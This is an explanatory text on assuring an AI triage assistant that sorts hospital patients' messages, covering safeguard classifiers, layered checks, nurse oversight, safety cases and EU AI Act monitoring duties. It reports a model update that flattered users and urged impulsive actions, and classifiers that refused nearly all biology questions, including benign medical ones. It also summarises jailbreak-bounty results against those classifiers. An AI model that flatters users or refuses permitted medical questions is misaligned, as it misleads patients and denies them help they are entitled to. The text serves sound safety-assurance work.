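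*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built decision trees for some common conditions into its patient records. Within a year, staff followed national guidelines over 90% of the time, compared with a national baseline of 40%, although Penda made other improvements in the same period. These fixed rules did much less for diagnosis and for the questions staff asked patients, because they could not cover the variety of cases the clinics saw.

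All these promises depend on the code working as intended. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that was supposed to stop an answer as soon as a classifier flagged it. The classifier worked, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through. The hospital's supplier should therefore send messages containing each listed phrase through the real portal and check that every one reaches the queue.

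### Mathematical proof

A more ambitious idea is to prove that an AI system is safe in the sense its users care about. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that a system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which needs three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings behave and how the system affects them. It can leave out a great deal, but it should include every effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.
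- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. It can do this with a proof, or by calculating a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation.

For the hospital, the world model might describe how illnesses lead to messages and how quickly nurses work through their queue. The specification might require that no patient with a heart attack waits more than two hours for a nurse. The verifier would then calculate how often the assistant could break that requirement.

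One objection is that "emergency" has no formal specification. Physicians disagree about individual messages, and none of them could write a formula that separates urgent messages from the rest. Supporters of the proposal can reply that its definition allows a set of specifications rather than just one. The hospital could formalise several physicians' criteria and require the assistant to forward any message that meets at least one physician's criteria for an emergency. This would produce more false alarms, but the physicians would not have to agree.

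That is a good answer to the disagreement among physicians. The harder problem is that their criteria concern the patient's body, while the assistant receives only text. A proof would therefore need a reliable mathematical account of how people write when they are having a heart attack. If that account left out patients who joke about their symptoms, the guarantee could be wrong even if the proof had no errors.

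Existing proofs about language models fall far short of what the hospital wants. Several establish limits, such as Amer and colleagues' proof about perfect guards and Wolf and colleagues' proof about prompts that bring out rare behaviour. Conformal methods give a guarantee, but only on average and only while new cases resemble the old ones. Researchers have also proved properties of small neural networks and of toy language models trained on one simple task. Nobody appears to have proved a bound on how often a commercial language model misreads ordinary messages. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token messages, so a verifier cannot check them one by one. It would need a formal way to group them, which again requires the missing specification.

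Proof is much more realistic for the code around the model. A supplier could prove that its routing program puts a message in the nurse's queue whenever it contains a listed phrase or has no valid label after one minute. The proof would hold for any model output, so the verifier would not have to analyse the model. Programmers can also specify phrases and time limits exactly. Such a proof would rule out errors like the one that let 128 tokens through, provided the specification covered them.

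### Safeguard classifiers

If no fixed rule captures the behaviour, a supplier can train a classifier to recognise it and measure the classifier's error rate. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its constitutional classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Training the classifiers starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It might allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each category, and software adds translated and rephrased versions. In the 2025 version, Anthropic used these examples to train two classifiers. One checked requests, and the other scored each answer as the guarded model wrote it and cut the answer off once the score passed a threshold.

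In an automated test that included new kinds of attack, a model with these classifiers refused over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% without them. The system also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to people who could defeat an earlier version, which refused far more harmless requests. After more than 3,000 hours, none of the 405 participants had obtained all ten forbidden answers in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bounty programme turned up one attack that worked across many questions.

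*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design that reduced both refusals and extra computing. A very small classifier, called a probe, monitors every exchange using numbers the main model already calculates as it writes. It passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. When Anthropic ran this design alongside real traffic for a month, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The design added about 1% to the computing needed. Testers found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per 1,000 attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older design.

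These rates, like the results of any test against attackers, measure the effort withstood, not the chance that the next attack will fail. Experts outside the bounty programme broke an intermediate version of the new design, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. Anthropic describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards on two of its 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

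### When a safeguard gets in the way of medicine

A weapons classifier does not detect heart attacks, but it can still affect a hospital that uses the model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology. A less capable model answered the requests they flagged. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that more than 95% of sessions were unaffected.

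That average was misleading for anyone asking about biology. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that one testing firm, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another, Artificial Analysis, found that the weaker model took over on about 8% of a broad set of tasks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though the model answered the question normally soon afterwards.

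Anthropic had chosen this caution so that it could release the model for other uses while it refined the classifier. It then rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that the update had reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests, and that users should notice the difference when asking about symptoms or laboratory results. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gave the same figure for medical and biology questions when Fable 5.1 came out in September, so the two reports may describe the same improvement.

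Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a stricter new Fable 5 classifier blocked one known attack in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless requests more often.

The hospital's supplier therefore needs to know which model answered each message. Suppose the main model misses 1 emergency in 2,000, but a safeguard sends 5% of emergencies to a weaker model that misses 1 in 50. The assistant would then miss about 1 in 680, which is over the hospital's limit even though the main model alone is well within it. The supplier should record every switch and test the assistant with the safeguards on. It should also treat a change to the developer's classifiers like a change of model, because either can alter the miss rate.

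The supplier could use the same technique to build a triage classifier. Clinicians would write the constitution, listing signs of an emergency and harmless complaints that resemble them, and a model would generate example messages. But these may be tidier than real ones, so the supplier should set the threshold and measure the error rate on messages from patients.

The supplier could save money by reserving the expensive check for doubtful cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such a design for Google's Gemini models. The design sets two thresholds on a cheap probe's score and sends only the cases between them to a more expensive language model. Widening the gap between the thresholds sends more cases to the second check, which costs more. In triage, the dangerous errors would be emergencies that the probe confidently scored as routine, since they would never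 reach the second check.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

Suppliers that cannot promise their software will be right often promise that a person will be involved. The value of that promise depends on what the person can see and what they do with that information.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients could serve as that person. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

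| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using models were no better at choosing a course of action than those without them, and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. Information was lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models' replies still included a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or more, but participants often left it out of their answers. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

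The participants were imagining an illness, and all three models are now old, so today's figures could be better. But neither standard medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures, so a newer model's exam score is not enough to show that the problem has gone away. The hospital would be unwise to assume that a patient wrongly told to "wait until Monday" will recognise the error and call an ambulance.

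Trained staff did better in Nairobi, where Penda used a language model to check its clinicians' work. The tool, AI Consult, ran GPT-4o in the background as clinicians filled in the patient's record. A green sign meant no concern, a yellow one offered optional advice, and clinicians had to acknowledge a red one before continuing. Korom and colleagues, some of whom worked for Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool.

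The way Penda introduced the tool made a large difference. Clinicians had to open an earlier version themselves and used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version started automatically, but in early tests it gave too many red warnings about details missing from patients' histories. Acting on all of them would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians recorded histories, so Penda loosened the criteria. Korom and colleagues warn that clinicians may start ignoring alerts that appear too often. The benefit grew after managers began encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

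A later randomised trial at Penda was less encouraging about patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool. The difference was not statistically significant, though a modest benefit to patients remains possible. Clinicians with the tool also wrote better notes and treatment plans.

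In the trial, experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in about 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Good advice often did not lead to the right decision, even when staff had to acknowledge it.

Laws that rely on human oversight usually expect people to check software, which may be harder than the arrangement at Penda, where software checked people. People tend to overlook things they rarely see. If the hospital's assistant misses 1 emergency in 100, the roughly 196,000 messages it marks as routine will include 40 emergencies, or 1 in 4,900. A nurse who read 200 of these messages per shift would come across an emergency only about once in 25 shifts.

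A law that only requires a human reviewer therefore leaves open the most important question, which is whether the review works. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring systems that people can oversee effectively, but the supplier still has to show what "effectively" means in practice. The hospital could mix past emergencies that the assistant had missed into the messages nurses read, and count how many they noticed. A regulator could ask for that number and for the time nurses have per message. The regulator could then give credit for good human review, which has an advantage over another classifier because a nurse who is unsure can telephone the patient.

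### The arithmetic of combined layers

Suppose the model misses 1 emergency in 100, or 40 a year, and a second check catches 90% of those. Four emergencies remain, which is exactly the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000. If the check catches only half of them, because both tend to fail on the same messages, 20 remain and the rate is 1 in 200. The general formula is:

combined miss rate = share the model misses × share of those misses that the check also misses

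Suppliers can easily use the wrong figure for the second factor. A check might catch 90% of all 4,000 emergencies and miss the other 400. If 20 of those 400 are among the model's 40 misses, the check catches only half of what the model lets through, and the system misses 20 emergencies, five times as many as the hospital allows. The supplier could still truthfully say, "Our classifier detects 90% of emergencies." The hospital should ask what share of the model's own misses the check catches.

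Measuring this takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a check catches at least 90% of the model's misses, the supplier could test it on 29 misses, and it would have to catch them all. But if the model misses 1 emergency in 100, the supplier has to run about 2,900 emergencies through it to collect 29 misses. Testing the complete system takes 2,995, which is only slightly more, so the supplier may as well do that instead. Testing the layers separately still helps the supplier find out which one to improve.

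Checks that work differently are more likely to fail on different messages. Cunningham and colleagues found that errors were more independent between their probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, even though all three had learned from similar examples. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and it cost less to run. The hospital's supplier might gain more from adding a phrase list or a simple statistical classifier than from having the same language model read each message twice.

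Every check also produces false alarms. If the second check flags 10% of the 196,000 routine messages, the nurse has 19,600 extra messages to review each year, or about 54 a day. That is about 540 extra reviews for each emergency found if the check catches 36 of the model's 40 misses, and 980 if it catches only 20. The hospital might consider even 980 reviews worthwhile to catch a heart attack, but the contract drafted earlier allows the assistant to forward no more than 5% of routine messages, or 9,800, so the supplier would breach that limit while meeting the one on missed emergencies.

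It could send the flagged messages to a more expensive model first and forward only those that this model also classified as urgent. A layer that can overrule a warning reduces work but may discard an emergency that an earlier layer had caught. If the second model filtered out 90% of the false alarms, the nurse would have 1,960 extra messages instead of 19,600. But if it also filtered out 2 of the 36 emergencies, six would go unread each year and the miss rate would rise to about 1 in 670.

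Adding more checks of the same text brings diminishing returns. Two independent checks that each caught 90% of what reached them would reduce a miss rate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. In practice, the messages that get past the first check are the hardest ones, so the second will probably catch a smaller share. Some messages may not contain enough information for anyone to recognise the danger. If eight of the hospital's 4,000 emergency messages contain only "please call me when you can", no check that relies on the text can bring the miss rate below 1 in 500 without forwarding every message like that.

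To do better, the hospital needs more information from the patient. The portal could ask a few fixed questions before accepting a message, such as whether the patient has chest pain or trouble breathing, and send any message with a "yes" answer straight to the nurse. The supplier could give an absolute guarantee that the portal will follow this rule. Catching urgent cases would still depend on patients answering correctly, and someone who thinks the pain is indigestion may tick "no".

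## Assembling the evidence and keeping it valid after release

When the hospital's supplier is ready to sell, it may have a test report, a description of its fixed rules, the developer's documentation and a study of how nurses use the queue. None of these documents alone can show whether the assistant is safe enough to read patients' messages. A safety case connects them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

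### A short safety case for the hospital

A safety case has four parts. The claim is the statement the supplier wants the hospital to accept. The evidence is records such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning from those records to the claim. The assumptions are whatever the supplier takes for granted in that reasoning.

A perfect score on 2,995 past emergencies supports a claim about next year's performance only if the supplier can argue that patients will keep writing in much the same way.

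The case below uses invented evidence. Its main claim is that the assistant is acceptably safe for sorting English messages that adults type in the hospital's portal. Every step of the argument must hold for this claim to hold.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Missing 1 emergency in 1,000 is tolerable | The hospital's risk analysis, and an audit showing that nurses now overlook 1 in 200 | The audit found most of the emergencies that nurses had overlooked |
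| The assistant met that limit in the test | 2,995 emergencies without a miss, with independent physicians as graders | The physicians noticed nearly every miss |
| Patients will go on writing as they did in the test messages (weakest step) | A random sample from the previous 24 months, and three months in which the assistant sorted new messages but nobody acted on the result | Patients won't write differently once software answers them |
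| The hospital runs the version that passed | Logs of the model version, instructions and threshold for every message | The developer changes nothing behind the same version name |
| Messages outside the tested conditions go to a nurse | Trial messages in Polish, photographs and a simulated outage | The software recognises such messages |
| Nurses read forwarded messages in time | Waiting times in the queue, including weekends | False alarms stay below 5% of routine messages |

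The step about how patients write is the weakest because nobody can observe next year's messages. Even the three-month trial leaves a gap, since nurses were still answering the patients. The supplier can't close that gap before launch, but it can state in advance how it will handle it. For example, it could compare the length and wording of each month's messages with those in the test, and send all messages to a nurse if the difference exceeds a stated amount.

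### Checking someone else's case

An assessor can work through five questions in order. A bad answer to an early one often makes the later ones irrelevant.

1. Does the claim match the duty? The assessor puts the two texts side by side. In a deficient case the subject has changed: the contract limits missed emergencies, but the supplier's claim is about overall accuracy or a certified quality-management system.
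2. Do the test cases match real use? The assessor asks how the supplier chose the messages and reads 50 of them. Tidy spelling and complete sentences suggest that someone wrote them for the test. Scripted messages also tend to be less colloquial, as Basu and colleagues found, so counting colloquial phrases in the test set and in the hospital's inbox is a quick check.
3. Who graded the answers? Warning signs include graders on the supplier's payroll and a language model as the only grader. A report without a single disagreement is also suspicious, because physicians who label thousands of vague messages independently will disagree about some.
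4. Did the supplier test the version it deployed? The assessor compares the model version, instructions, threshold and safeguards in the report with the live settings. A deficient report gives only a product name, or is older than the latest change to the instructions.
5. What would have counted as failure? The assessor asks for a dated document that fixed the number of cases and permitted misses, and for the results of every run. A supplier without that document may have chosen the limit after seeing the result. A failed run that the supplier now calls a "pilot" is another bad sign.

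### How far AI developers have got

British regulators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have relied on safety cases for decades. The practice is new for the most advanced AI models, and Feakins and colleagues call the debate about it nascent. The closest thing in EU law is the Code of Practice's model report, in which a developer justifies releasing a model.

Some early work used inability arguments, in which the developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute helped write a template for such an argument about cyberattacks in 2024. The argument fails once a model gains the ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" cyber level in the company's own framework. The developer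 of such a model has to argue that the model's training and safeguards will hold, which is much harder to support.

OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold that month until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In September it proposed safety cases for training runs. Such a case concerns harm during training and internal testing, so the hospital would learn nothing from it about missed emergencies. The developer also has to make the case before the model exists. In August OpenAI was gathering evidence from smaller runs, and a case built on such evidence would have to assume that the larger model will behave like the smaller ones, which is probably its weakest step.

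### The danger of arguing for safety

Critics object that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued this in 2011. An earlier example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for about 30 years.

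Leveson proposes reversing the task and looking for ways the system could cause harm. The hospital could pay two emergency physicians to argue that the assistant is unsafe by searching for messages it misreads. They might find a whole type of emergency that the test left out, though their results would not give a miss rate. Another remedy is to record every serious objection in the case, along with the supplier's answer and the evidence that would prove the objection right. Neither remedy helps much if a manager can overrule the objectors because the numbers look good, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

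### How OpenAI's tests missed a flattering model

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

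The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery, so good scores could not show whether the model flattered users. The company had also given the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old version. They seemed to like it, but people often like flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the figures over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

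A triage assistant built on the flattering version of GPT-4o might have agreed more readily with a patient who wrote "it's probably just indigestion". The assistant's supplier might not have known about the change, because OpenAI had not proactively announced the update and its release notes gave too little detail. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, all under the same name.

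### Other ways a guarantee expires

If the developer allows it, a supplier can avoid silent updates by fixing the model version, but only until the developer retires that version. Retirement also removes a source of evidence, because nobody can then rerun a disputed message on the old model to find out why the assistant misread it.

A tested rate can also stop being valid even if the model doesn't change. A new instruction not to alarm patients could lead the assistant to forward fewer messages. If the supplier connects the assistant to the appointment calendar, it may start to treat "chest again, can I come Thursday?" as a booking request. If the hospital takes over a maternity clinic, the new patients will describe emergencies that the test hardly covered.

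### How many months a decline could go unnoticed

Suppose one of these changes raises the assistant's miss rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The hospital receives about 333 emergencies a month, so misses rise from one every three months to about 3.3 a month. How soon the hospital notices depends on how it discovers misses. The calculation below assumes that every miss has the same chance of being discovered, independently of the others, and that any discovery is immediate.

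Suppose the hospital raises the alarm when it learns of three misses within a set period. To have a 95% chance of an alarm at the worse rate, the period must be long enough for the hospital to expect 6.3 known misses, because the chance of learning of fewer than three is then:

e^−6.3 × (1 + 6.3 + 6.3²/2) ≈ 0.05

The number of months is therefore 6.3 divided by the product of 3.33 and the share of misses that are discovered. The shares in the second and third rows are invented.

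| How misses come to light | Share discovered | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses reread every message | All | About 2 |
| Staff compare emergency admissions with recent messages | 1 in 4 | About 8 |
| Patients complain, or a doctor happens to notice | 1 in 10 | About 19 |
| Nurses read a random 5% of the messages the assistant did not forward | 1 in 20 | About 38 |

If the assistant still misses only 1 in 1,000, each period has about a 3% chance of a false alarm. A false alarm would lead to an unnecessary retest, whereas 38 months at the worse rate would mean about 127 missed emergencies.

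The supplier can find out sooner by combining reports from its customers. If ten similar hospitals each discover 1 miss in 4, this cuts the wait from eight months to about three weeks. The supplier could also run 630 stored emergencies through the live system every night. At a miss rate of 1 in 100, it would expect 6.3 misses on the first night, which gives the same chance of an alarm as two months in which every miss was discovered.

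The nightly run can detect a change in the model but not a change in how patients write, and it covers only the kinds of emergency in the stored set. Real use should therefore supply new test cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this. When limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed failures that the existing tests had missed, the company paused access and built new tests from those failures before restoring access.

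### Monitoring after release

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also have a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. A plan that relies only on complaints would be hard to defend, because the provider must collect data "actively".

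This is a process duty, and the Act does not specify how large a decline the monitoring must be able to detect. A supplier that relied only on the 5% sample would be collecting data actively and systematically, but could take more than three years to notice a tenfold rise in misses. A regulator can expose this weakness by asking how soon the plan would detect such a rise.

The supplier also needs to know which patients later arrived as emergencies. Only the hospital has that information, so the contract should require the hospital to share it in a form that privacy law allows.

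The European Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. The template will be voluntary, according to the amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026). If the assistant is a medical device, the supplier may build these elements into the monitoring that device law already requires.

In practice, the duties on monitoring and incidents probably start in December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement to those dates covers the first three sections of Chapter III, while these duties are in Chapter IX. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed.

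### Reporting a serious incident

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a serious incident to include a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The assistant's failure to spot the patient's heart attack would probably qualify if earlier treatment would have prevented the damage.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the supplier to report as soon as it establishes a link between the assistant and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if the patient dies, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

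The reporting period can start when the deployer learns of the incident, so a hospital that takes two weeks to tell its supplier may leave the supplier only one day to report. The contract should require the deployer to notify the supplier the same day.

After reporting, the supplier must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the assistant in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Once it has informed them, it can lower the forwarding threshold immediately, but it should save the old settings and logs before making the change. If the developer is about to retire the model, the supplier should also ask for continued access.

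For a medical device, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only infringements of fundamental rights. The supplier would report the missed heart attack under medical-device law instead.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes one aim of incident reporting as creating an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. This could work well for dramatic failures, but it will work poorly for misses that nobody connects with the assistant, because the supplier can't report an incident it never hears about.

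### When a change needs a new assessment

A change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if only the current customer keeps using the system.

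Replacing the language model can change the miss rate, so an unplanned replacement will probably qualify as a substantial modification. A supplier could argue that the definition requires compliance to be "affected" and that the new model may be just as good, but Recital 128 of the EU AI Act refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. A recital only guides interpretation, but a supplier would have trouble explaining why it treats a new operating system as significant and a new language model as routine.

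The supplier may be able to avoid a new assessment by stating in the initial one that it will replace the model from time to time, and that each new model must first pass the triage test on fresh messages. It is unclear whether such a plan counts as foreseeing a model that nobody has built yet. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), which drew on input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, treats a vendor's switch to a newer model as an ambiguous case. It also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A regulator should be wary of a plan broad enough to cover any model without a test.

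Article 43 expressly protects planned changes only in systems that keep learning after release. An assistant whose supplier occasionally installs a new model doesn't obviously fit that description. Even for medical devices that keep learning, Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds the overlap between the AI Act and device law unclear.

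The hospital can also make a substantial modification. CERRE gives the example of a personnel department that lowers the cut-off for shortlisting candidates on the vendor's settings page, which may change the system's risks without any change to the code. If the hospital raised the assistant's forwarding threshold to give its nurses less work, the hospital might become the provider of the modified system. The supplier can prevent this by locking the setting or testing a permitted range in advance.

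Some harmful changes fall outside the definition of substantial modification. CERRE describes a hospital where one vendor's system rates patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's system uses the rating to decide when to warn the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a planned change, and its ratings become more accurate. The warning system now receives ratings unlike those its maker tested it on, and may perform worse even though it has not changed. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification. Article 72 partly addresses this by requiring providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but they can do this only if the hospital tells them which systems it has connected.

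The AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. For now, CERRE points to the European Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect. After a change of model, the hospital's supplier could keep its tests of the phrase list and of the link to the nurse's queue, but would have to rerun the triage test.
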